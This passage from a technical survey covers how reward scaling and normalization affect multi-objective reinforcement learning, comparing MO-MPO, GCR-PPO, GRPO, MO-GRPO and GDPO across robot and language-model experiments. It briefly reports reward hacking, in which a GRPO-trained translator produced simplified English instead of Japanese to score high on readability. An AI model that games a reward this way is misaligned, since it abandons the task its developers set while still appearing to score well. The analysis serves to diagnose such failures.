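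In both systems, the normalized returns guide the model and do not enter a weighted sum, where they would distort the weights. On a smooth front, policies that are optimal for weights near w and 1 − w trade the objectives at a rate of w/(1 − w), so the second objective's local range is about w/(1 − w) times the first's. Dividing each return by its local range and then applying the same weights would square the ratio of the weights. A designer who entered 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.5, would get the policy for a ratio of 2.25, or weights of about 0.69 and 0.31.

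### The schemes compared

In the table, a shift means adding the same constant to every policy's return.

| Scheme | Divisor | Data needed | Unaffected by | What a weight values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | A chosen constant | None from training | Shifts; changes of unit if the constant is converted | The chosen amount |
| Min-max | Utopia minus nadir | The ends of the front | Shifts and changes of unit | A full swing along the front |
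| Z-score | Standard deviation | A sample of returns | Shifts and changes of unit | One standard deviation in the sample |
| Median and quartiles | Interquartile range | A sample of returns | Shifts, changes of unit and a few outliers | The spread of the middle half |
| Reference policy | Its absolute return | A trained policy for each objective | Changes of unit | What the reference policy earns |
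| Running maximum | Best return so far | Training history | Changes of unit | The best return so far, counted from zero |
| Running minimum and maximum | Widest range so far | Training history | Shifts and changes of unit | The widest swing so far |
| PopArt | Running standard deviation | Training history | Shifts and changes of unit, in the normalized output | One raw unit or one standard deviation, depending on the output used |
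| Neighbourhood | Range among similar weights | Trajectories labelled with weights | Shifts and changes of unit | A swing among similar policies |

### Fixed ranges or current data

Decision analysts face the same choice between global scales, which they set in advance, and local scales, which they fit to the options at hand. The argument for fixed ranges is that a weight keeps its meaning from one run to the next, and someone other than the engineer can check it.

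With better brakes, the robot's policies earned (10, 7.5), (6, 7.9) and (0, 8) in deliveries and safety points, so hurrying had become almost safe. If the ranges stay fixed at 10 and 8, equal weights still value a safety point at 1.25 deliveries, and the robot sensibly hurries. If the software recomputes the ranges from these policies, the safety range shrinks to 0.5, which makes a safety point worth 20 deliveries. The robot then takes care at crossings, giving up four deliveries for 0.4 safety points.

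Fixed ranges have to be set in advance, however, and a bad estimate can do harm. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, give some evidence of this from outside reinforcement learning. Their system learns how much a user minds each feature of an explanation, such as the number of facts it cites, by asking the user to choose between pairs of explanations. The standard approach divides each feature by an estimate of its nadir value, which they computed in advance from nearly completed puzzles. The estimates were too high, so the normalized features covered only a small part of their scale.

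In tests with simulated users on Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles, this led to significantly worse explanations than scaling by current data, using either the largest value seen so far or the larger value in the latest pair. Using the latest pair worked best on average. However, this result is about how quickly a system learns weights. Such a system can tolerate a changing scale because it keeps correcting its weights in response to the user's choices, whereas a designer who states weights once has no such feedback.

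Normalizing with current data makes more sense when nobody knows the ranges, as with a newly learned reward model, or when the designer wants each objective to keep a given share of influence on training. Keeping those shares fixed means the exchange rate has to change as the spread of the rewards changes. When the weights are supposed to record a chosen trade-off, a reasonable compromise is to measure the ranges in pilot runs, agree on the weights based on those ranges, and then freeze both. PopArt on the value network and a common divisor for the advantages can still keep the numbers at a workable size, since neither needs to alter the agreed exchange rates.

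## Experiments on control tasks

In 2020, Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MO-MPO), which limits each objective's influence instead of weighting it. Later methods have built on MO-MPO, but its experiments still show clearly how rescaling a reward affects a trained agent.

### How MO-MPO works

For each objective k, MO-MPO trains a network to estimate Qₖ(s, a), the return on that objective after taking action a in state s. It then improves the policy in two steps.

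First, it computes an improved action distribution for each objective:

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)

Here π is the current policy and ηₖ is a temperature. A lower temperature shifts the distribution further towards the best actions. The designer gives each objective a budget εₖ, which caps the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between qₖ and π. The algorithm finds the temperature at which the divergence reaches this cap. In the second step, it fits a single policy to all the improved distributions, with a further limit on the overall change in the policy.

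Suppose the delivery robot chooses policy A (hurry) and policy B (take care at crossings) half the time each, and A makes four more deliveries than B. With a budget of 0.02, the improved distribution for deliveries gives A a probability of 60 per cent, at a temperature of about 9.9. If each delivery is worth 100 points, A's lead becomes 400 points and the temperature that uses up the budget rises to about 990, but the distribution stays the same.

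This holds in general because the algorithm chooses the temperature that minimizes

ηₖεₖ + ηₖ E[log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)]

where E is the average over states. Multiplying both Qₖ and ηₖ by c multiplies the whole expression by c. The minimum therefore moves from ηₖ to cηₖ, and the ratio Qₖ/ηₖ doesn't change.

For the same reason, a budget does not set an exchange rate between objectives. B leads by five safety points, so with a budget of 0.02 the improved distribution for safety gives B a probability of 60 per cent. The policy that best fits both distributions is their average, so the robot chooses A and B equally often. The result would be the same if B's lead were 0.05 points or 500, whereas a weighted sum with equal weights would choose A at 0.05 and B at 500.

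The size of a difference between actions' values does matter when there are many states. One temperature applies to all of them, so an objective has most of its influence in the states where its values differ most. But its total influence stays the same. If better brakes made every action almost equally safe, safety would still influence the policy as much as before. Normalizing with current data has a similar effect.

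### Rescaling a reward without changing the weights

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with one state and three actions. Going right was best for the first objective, going left was best for the second, and going up was a compromise. They compared MO-MPO with a version of the same algorithm that used a weighted sum, then multiplied the first reward by 20 and trained both again. The table shows the action each policy favoured.

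| Intended preference | Weights | Weighted sum, original rewards | Weighted sum, first reward × 20 | MO-MPO, both scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5, 0.5 | Up | Right | Up |
| First objective | 0.9, 0.1 | Right | Right | Right |
| Second objective | 0.1, 0.9 | Left | Right | Left |

The weighted sum behaved as the rescaling rule predicts. After the change of scale, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 were equivalent to weights of 0.69 and 0.31 in the original units. Dividing the first weight by 20 would have restored the original policies. The test therefore shows what happens when someone forgets to convert the weights or doesn't know that the scale has changed.

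The same applies to a larger test with a simulated humanoid, which had to run fast without using much energy. When the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by ten, the weighted-sum policies no longer ran well, but the MO-MPO policies still did. The penalty weights stayed at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which after the change were equivalent to about 0.09, 0.34 and 0.53 in the original units. In their main comparison on this task, the researchers had not tried any penalty weight above 0.15.

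### MO-MPO against weighted sums

On the running, pressing and turning tasks, the main comparisons used between 10 and 100 settings of the weights or budgets. The peg task used one setting, with equal weights or equal budgets, and ten runs of each method. The table gives the hypervolume of the resulting policies, where higher is better. Units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

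| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, partway through training | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Humanoid running, after training | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Robot hand pressing a block gently | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial gently | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand touching, lifting and orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Humanoid imitating recorded movements | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

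After training, the advantage was fairly small on the running task, about 11 per cent, and there was none on the peg task, whose three objectives don't compete and have similar scales. On the imitation task, the weighted sum had the higher hypervolume. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that this came from policies that put far too much or too little emphasis on joint velocities, and they report less jittering of the feet with their method. They trained only a handful of policies on that task because each run took so much computation.

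On Deep Sea Treasure, MO-MPO found all ten points on the Pareto front and the weighted sum found eight. But the researchers tried 303 settings for MO-MPO and 101 for the weighted sum, and they expected the weighted sum to find all ten with a better choice of weights.

MO-MPO may improve the learning process more than final performance. In another experiment, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole without pressing hard. When trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives, the arm at first learned only one of them, with either of two pairs of weights. With MO-MPO it improved on both from the start, and on each objective it matched the better of the two weighted-sum policies. Each setting had only one training run.

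Budgets also need tuning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues generally choose values between 0.001 and 0.1. High budgets can make learning unstable because early value estimates are unreliable, while low budgets slow learning down. The ratio between budgets matters most. Abdolmaleki and colleagues advise giving the task a larger budget than the penalties, because otherwise the agent may learn to do nothing.

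### What later work made of budgets

*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by much the same group, points out that MO-MPO works only if the first step meets each budget exactly, which ordinary policy-gradient methods can't guarantee. It proposes an alternative, DiME, which also computes a distribution for each objective but applies weights in the second step, when it fits the policy. With weights of 0.7 on deliveries and 0.3 on safety, the weighted average of the robot's two distributions would give a 54 per cent chance of choosing A.

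The paper describes these weights as more interpretable than budgets, which seems right because each weight is an objective's share in the average. The weights still measure influence rather than an exchange rate between objectives. They are independent of the rewards' scale only if the first step is too, as when it sets temperatures to meet a KL limit.

Budgets suit objectives whose relative worth is unknown. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (2023) uses MO-MPO to train agents with one or more teacher policies. The first objective is the task, and each of the others is to stay close to a teacher. A designer is unlikely to know how much task reward a unit of closeness is worth, but may well know which objective should have more influence.

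### When objectives pull in opposite directions

Rewards on the same scale can still conflict. An objective's gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. *Safe and Balanced* (2024), which concerns learning under safety constraints, separates two problems with these gradients. They can differ in size, in which case the largest can dominate the update, or they can point in opposing directions, in which case improving one objective makes another worse.

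*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) addresses the second difficulty and deliberately leaves the relative sizes of the rewards unchanged. It divides all the advantages by a common number to preserve the ratios through which the designer's weights take effect. Rescaling each advantage separately would erase those ratios.

GCR-PPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. It divides the rewards into task rewards, such as a reward for moving at the commanded speed, and regularizers, such as penalties on motor torque. When a regularizer's gradient opposes a task's, GCR-PPO removes the opposing part of the regularizer's gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (4, 0) and the penalty gradient is (−1, 2), PPO would add them to get (3, 2). GCR-PPO first changes the penalty gradient to (0, 2), so the update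 becomes (4, 2).

The researchers compared the two algorithms on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each per task. GCR-PPO earned a higher average reward on ten tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on four of them. On one task, a four-legged robot walking over rough ground, GCR-PPO was significantly worse, though by only about 1 per cent. The average gain was 4.6 per cent.

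Gains were larger on tasks where gradients conflicted more (rank correlation 0.74). A quadcopter task averaged 0.15 conflicting pairs of gradients, and its reward rose only from 64.2 to 64.9. A task in which a two-legged robot walks and moves its arms averaged 31 conflicting pairs, and its reward rose from 23.5 to 33.1.

The researchers also added objectives to two humanoid tasks. The average gain was 80 per cent on running, with up to four added objectives such as long strides or a low hip height. PPO often learned to run, but not in the requested style. The gain was only 2.6 per cent on throwing, where many of the added requirements could not be satisfied together by any method.

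Both algorithms were scored on the same total reward, which PPO tries to maximize directly. PPO's lower scores therefore mean that it often failed to find the best policy for the given weights. A designer who saw only the PPO robot might have changed the weights when the problem was in the training.

But GCR-PPO doesn't strictly follow the weights either. At the best policy for a weighted sum of one task reward and one penalty, the two gradients are typically equal and opposite. GCR-PPO would remove the penalty's gradient there and keep following the task's. Its rule that tasks come first therefore adds a preference that the weights don't express. On the humanoid tasks with added objectives, removing this rule reduced the gain on running to 31 per cent and made throwing 65 per cent worse than with PPO.

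The experiments support resolving conflicts, but they don't test whether keeping the ratios was better than erasing them, because none of the variants normalized each reward separately.

### Policies that take weights as an input

*GraphAllocBench* and the controllability study, both from 2026, test whether networks that take weights as an input do what the weights ask.

In *GraphAllocBench*, an agent allocates resources in a simulated city. On a problem with smooth objectives, the benchmark's own agent reached the full hypervolume of the true front. It reached 70 per cent on two problems with oscillations or spikes in the objectives, and only 28 per cent on a third problem, whose front was not convex. Nearly half of its solutions to the third problem were dominated by its other solutions. The researchers attribute the failures partly to large jumps between neighbouring points on the front,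 which are hard for a network to predict from smoothly changing weights.

This agent uses a smoothed Tchebycheff rule and normalizes each objective by the largest value so far, so the weighted sum isn't the cause of these failures. Some of the failures are avoidable, since another method, Pareto Set Learning, reached 94 and 89 per cent on the first two difficult problems. On the third, none of the four methods tested did better than 28 per cent, and the results varied widely between runs.

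The agent nevertheless responded to the weights in the right direction. *GraphAllocBench* measures this with an ordering score, which is 1 if an objective's value always rises with its weight and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. The agent scored at least 0.95 on all three difficult problems. An agent can therefore follow changes in the weights and still miss most of the front. Conversely, on problems with 100 kinds of demand, a larger hypervolume came with a lower ordering score.

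de las Heras Molins and colleagues make this response to weights their main subject and call it controllability. They describe linear weights as "interpretable" and as a way to understand the relative importance of objectives. Their measure is the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return across 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means that it always brings a lower one. They selected their best agents from 30 training runs per game. The third game in the table is a battle between two teams.

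| Game | Objective | Reward per event | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoid collisions | −1 | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |
| Team battle | Avoid dying | −1 | 0.52 |
| Team battle | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
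| Team battle | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |

The Tetris agent followed its weights well. When the researchers changed the weights during a game to reward only rotation, it soon began to rotate pieces much more often. In Snake, as mentioned earlier, the return from eating remains tended to fall as the weight on that objective rose. In the team battle, the weight on towers had almost no effect.

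Standard measures did not show these differences. In the team battle, an ordinary PPO agent that ignored the weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the agent that used them.

The rewards' scales may explain some of the failures. The researchers kept the games' original reward sizes during training and normalized returns only for evaluation. In Snake, the penalty for a collision is 100 times the reward for eating remains. Even with a weight of 0.9 on remains and 0.1 on collisions, one collision cancels 11 meals, so the 0.9 doesn't mean "mostly eat remains", as a designer might expect. But scale can't be the whole explanation. The Tetris rewards also differ by up to a factor of 100, and experience points have by far the smallest reward in the table but a correlation of 0.74. Retraining the agents with rescaled rewards would help settle this.

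Even a perfect correlation would show only that returns rise in the right order, not that weights work as exchange rates. If raising the weight on safety from 0.1 to 0.9 gained the robot a total of one hundredth of a safety point, through ten small increases, the correlation would still be 1. The study therefore tests whether a user can push behaviour in a chosen direction, which is a weaker property than the word "interpretable" suggests.

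### Many weights can work

Some of the best evidence that weights need not be tuned precisely comes from simulated arm movement. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies to control a model arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The reward had up to three parts: a bonus for pressing the correct button, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it, and a penalty for effort.

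Without the effort penalty, the weights hardly mattered. Every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100 per cent success rate, although training took twice as long at 100 as at 8. Changing the distance weight also made little difference. In their discussion, Selder and colleagues describe the distance weights as spanning three orders of magnitude, but the values listed run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100. They conclude that designers can choose from a fairly wide range of weights.

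This result fits the theory. Moving towards the button reduces the distance penalty and also brings the bonus closer, so the two objectives mostly favour the same behaviour. If one policy is best on both objectives, it is best at every weight. The objectives were also aligned in the peg task from the MO-MPO experiments, where the choice between weights and budgets made no difference.

Agents with similar success rates can still behave differently. With low distance weights, some agents pressed a button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts. When the bonus weight was 0.25 or below, agents typically moved to the button but failed to press it.

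Effort does conflict with the task, and here the weights mattered more. Selder and colleagues tested four ways of measuring effort. For some measures, success began to fall once the effort weight reached about 2. Above 10, agents using three of the four measures could not complete the task, and some didn't move at all. The fourth measure, which penalizes only the squared muscle signals, worked over the widest range of weights. An effort weight that is safe with one measure may therefore be too high with another.

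The frequency of rewards also mattered. In a task where the finger had to follow a moving target, the agent could earn the bonus at every time step. A bonus weight of 8, which had worked well for pressing buttons, made tracking worse, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked.

A case study of a four-legged robot shows a similar pattern, in which many reward settings perform about equally well but performance collapses past a certain point. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had an AI agent tune the rewards for walking on rough ground over more than 70 experiments. Some early settings with strong penalties failed completely, with every episode ending because the robot's body touched the ground. After the agent weakened the penalties, further tuning brought only small gains. The lowest error in following the commanded speed was 0.271, 0.266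 and 0.263 in three successive rounds, and two more rounds brought no improvement. The study used one robot with few runs per setting, and the terrain and reward terms also changed along the way, so it can't isolate the effect of any one weight.

### Where the sharp limits come from

Results are most sensitive to the weights when a penalty is almost large enough to make doing nothing the best policy. The delivery robot, for example, stays parked when the weight on deliveries is below 1/3. Training can make the problem worse because, early on, the agent incurs the penalty without yet earning much reward.

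Suppose a trained robot makes ten deliveries per shift, an untrained one makes one, and each uses four units of energy. If one delivery and one unit of energy have equal weight, the trained robot scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the untrained one scores 1 − 4 = −3. A parked robot scores zero, so the untrained robot may learn to stay parked before it learns how to deliver. With the delivery weight fixed at 1, moving is worthwhile for the trained robot at any energy weight below 2.5, but for the untrained one only below 0.25. Between those two values, the outcome may depend on how the robot explores as well as on the weights.

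Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw something similar when their robot hand had to press a block gently. With weighted sums, it quickly learned either to press the block or to avoid impacts, but not both. If a robot doesn't move, its designer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the penalty is too high for any robot or only for one that is still learning. The designer can find out by first training without the penalty, then measuring how much reward a competent robot earns and how much effort it uses. Selder and colleagues also recommend starting without an effort penalty, and adding one only if the movements are unstable.

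## Experiments on language models trained with several rewards

GRPO normalizes each answer's reward against the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt, so a weight's effect depends on whether the developer applies it before or after normalization.

Developers commonly multiply each answer's rewards by their weights and add them to get a total R. The answer's advantage is then

A = (R − group mean of R)/(group standard deviation of R)

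Dividing by the standard deviation keeps advantages comparable across prompts with different reward ranges, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

Within one prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales every total by the same factor and leaves the exchange rates between rewards unchanged. Across prompts, it can remove the effect of a weight. Suppose every answer to an easy question is correct and the answers differ only in length. Correctness adds the same constant to each total, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The length weight then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and a length weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. The weights affect the advantages only in groups where at least two rewards vary.

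*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports serious harm from this effect in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny bonus meant to guide learning can supply most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. In those experiments, this division alone made the difference between catastrophic and benign training.

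### Why the most variable reward dominates

In a large group, the advantage is the total R shifted and rescaled, so its correlation with any reward is the same as the total's. For unweighted rewards with standard deviations σₖ, and a total with standard deviation σ, *MO-GRPO* derives

correlation of reward k with the advantage = (σₖ² + covariances of reward k with the other rewards)/(σₖσ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward k and the advantage is σₖ/σ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward accounts for 96 per cent of the variance in the training signal. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the final division by σ, which leaves these correlations unchanged.

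MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards together. Each reward then has a variance of 1. If the n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. As with other z-scores, the rewards' units and zero points no longer affect the result. The published method adds the normalized rewards with equal coefficients, and the paper leaves unequal weights to future work.

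The researchers first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem with 50 actions and three noisy rewards. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first reward was subtracted from the second. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. Most of the variation in the first reward is noise, and when the rewards are summed, as in GRPO and Dr. GRPO, that noise drowns out the third reward, which is almost exact. The experiment is weak evidence about trade-offs because, as the paper defines the rewards, the same action has the highest expected value on all three.

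A small standard deviation can also mean that a reward is almost entirely noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for that prompt. Separate normalization therefore helps when a reward that varies widely is noisy, but can hurt when the answers hardly differ on a reward.

### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

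The English–Japanese translation test does involve a trade-off. One reward was BLEURT, an automatic score for translation quality, and the other was a score for how easy the Japanese is to read. The researchers trained three small models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each one translated better than its starting version. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Translation quality | Readability | Preferred by the judge |
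|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability varied more within groups than quality did, and GRPO mostly optimized readability. In one example, the model wrote a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. This avoided difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability.

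GRPO also raised readability and lowered quality in the other two models, though the judge still preferred their translations to those of the starting versions 66 and 53 per cent of the time. With Qwen, one of the two, MO-GRPO left quality at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8 per cent of the time. Something must have improved that neither average reward captured, so a better balance between the two rewards can't be the only reason for the judge's preference.

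A flawed reward caused part of the problem. In a similar English–Chinese test, Llama produced non-Chinese text 68.7 per cent of the time after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, the rates fell to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent. The choice of normalization then mattered much less, with the judge preferring GRPO's translations to the starting model's 71.5 per cent of the time and MO-GRPO's 74.0 per cent.

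In another comparison, the researchers replaced the group statistics with fixed means and standard deviations measured beforehand on older translation data. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO exploited the readability score, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. However, they found that fixed scales could make learning unstable because statistics differ between kinds of text.

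Giving rewards equal influence can also stop learning when they conflict. On a general instruction-following task, one reward came from a model that tends to favour long answers, and the other measured closeness to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. The researchers call this the best behaviour when both rewards matter, but it results from giving opposed rewards equal influence. If two normalized rewards have a correlation of −0.9, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1.41 if they are uncorrelated. A developer who would accept somewhat worse lengths for better answers needs unequal weights.

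### Different totals with the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same separate normalization for a different reason. In its example, two answers to a question are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same even though the better answer earns both rewards instead of one.

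| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them. So an answer that passes both tests when the other fails both gets twice the advantage of one that passes just one more test than the other. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps their size steady as developers add rewards. The table shows the values before this rescaling.

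In this example, if correctness has a weight of 1, GRPO with two answers gives the same advantages for any brevity weight between 0 and 1. The weight only sets the order of priority: if just one answer is correct, it gets the higher advantage, and otherwise the answer with the higher brevity reward does. With GDPO, a brevity weight of 0.3 makes an advantage based on brevity alone 0.3 times as large as one based on correctness alone. GRPO becomes more sensitive to the weights in larger groups, except where only one reward varies.

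### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two versions of Qwen2.5 to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They report averages over five runs.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
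| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improved both measures, which shifting emphasis between the rewards would not usually achieve. But the experiment doesn't establish why. Removing the division restores the distinction between totals of 0 and 1 and totals of 0 and 2, yet that version never learned the format. Separate normalization also changes the relative weight of a reward with a range of 6 and one with a range of 1. A run that rescaled the rewards before summing them would have helped separate the effect of this change from the effect of preserving distinctions between totals.

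In the mathematics experiments, three models earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards had the same range, so their units were not an issue. The table gives results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
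| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened the answers drastically and lost some accuracy, but GDPO lost less. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is therefore true for length but not for accuracy.

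For programming, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks when only two rewards were used. With all three, their pass rates were close, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

### Lowering a weight with little effect

In the study's most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They then repeated the runs with a conditional length reward, which the model could earn only if its answer was also correct. The table gives the share of AIME answers that exceeded the length limit.

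| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional reward | GDPO, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight made almost no difference, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced the number of overlong answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then fewer than 5 per cent of answers were too long, compared with 85.6 per cent before training.

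Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the objectives. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a competition problem, and they argue that a model often maximizes a much easier objective regardless of the weights. In the smaller model's training, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell and recovered only later.

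Another explanation, which does not depend on difficulty, is the exchange rate between correctness and length. Suppose a short answer to a problem is correct with probability p and a long one with probability q. With a length weight of w, the short answer earns p + w on average and the long one earns q, so the long answer earns more only if q − p exceeds w. At a weight of 0.5, thinking for longer would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. On AIME, the models trained with the ordinary length reward were at most about five points less accurate than the starting model. Few problems are likely to offer such a large gain, so even a perfect optimizer might behave almost identically at weights of 0.5 and 1.

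With the conditional reward, a short answer earns p(1 + w), so the long one is better if q/p exceeds 1 + w. If a short answer has a 20 per cent chance of success and a long one has 30 per cent, the short answer is better at all four weights under the ordinary reward, but the long answer is better under the conditional reward when the length weight is below 0.5. The condition therefore moves the breakpoint weight into the range Liu and colleagues tested.

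The experiment can't show whether the model favored the length reward because it was easier to earn or because, at these weights, it was nearly always worth earning. Difficulty is still a plausible confounder, since an agent may learn to earn an easy reward long before it discovers what it is giving up. A developer can check for this by comparing the trained model with the best policy under the exchange rate the weights imply, if they can estimate that policy.

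Liu and colleagues describe the conditional results as changing steadily with the weight. In the table, GRPO's results do, but GDPO's changed mostly between weights of 1 and 0.75 and hardly at all below that. At a weight of 1, the condition raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the starting model's 55.4 per cent.

GDPO also enforces the length limit more strictly than the stated weight suggests. Suppose half of 16 answers are correct and one is too long. The length reward then has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the overlong answer's normalized length score is −3.75. With a weight of 0.25, this lowers the answer's advantage by 0.94, about as much as being wrong does. Under summed GRPO, the same violation lowers the advantage by about 0.45 if length and correctness are uncorrelated. This fits GDPO's lower rates of overlong answers in the table, though it may not be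 the only cause.

Which reward is easier to learn depends on the task. In the equal-weight experiments in *SAW* (2026), a model learning to call tools soon stopped gaining correctness reward while its format reward was still changing. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that a format reward can instead reach its limit early, and uses the same separate normalization as MO-GRPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds a factor to GDPO's weights that reflects how close each reward is to its limit, so the weights it applies can change during training.

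### Effective weights and correlated rewards

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation σₖ also divides its weight wₖ by σₖ, as in other normalization schemes. Olaleye and colleagues prove that GDPO's training follows a sum of the raw rewards weighted by wₖ/σₖ, as long as the standard deviations stay fixed.

GDPO computes σₖ separately for each prompt, so the effective weights differ between prompts. With pass-or-fail rewards and four answers per prompt, σₖ is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four answers get the same reward, so the weights barely change. With continuous rewards, they can change a lot. In one experiment by Olaleye and colleagues, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers with nonzero accuracy. When all four answers to a prompt fell in that range, GDPO magnified the small differences between their length rewards by rescaling them to a standard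 deviation of 1.

Developers who don't want variation shared by correlated rewards to count twice can use whitening, which transforms the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components with a variance of 1. Many transformations do this, and Olaleye and colleagues choose the one that keeps each component closest to its original reward. Their method, WAS-PO, applies the stated weights to these components.

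With two normalized rewards A₁ and A₂ and weights a and b, the ordinary sum can be rewritten in terms of what the rewards share and how they differ:

aA₁ + bA₂ = ½(a + b)(A₁ + A₂) + ½(a − b)(A₁ − A₂)

If ρ is the correlation between the rewards, whitening divides the first term by √(1 + ρ) and the second by √(1 − ρ). When ρ is positive, this shrinks the shared part and enlarges the difference. The new weight on the second reward is

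(a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

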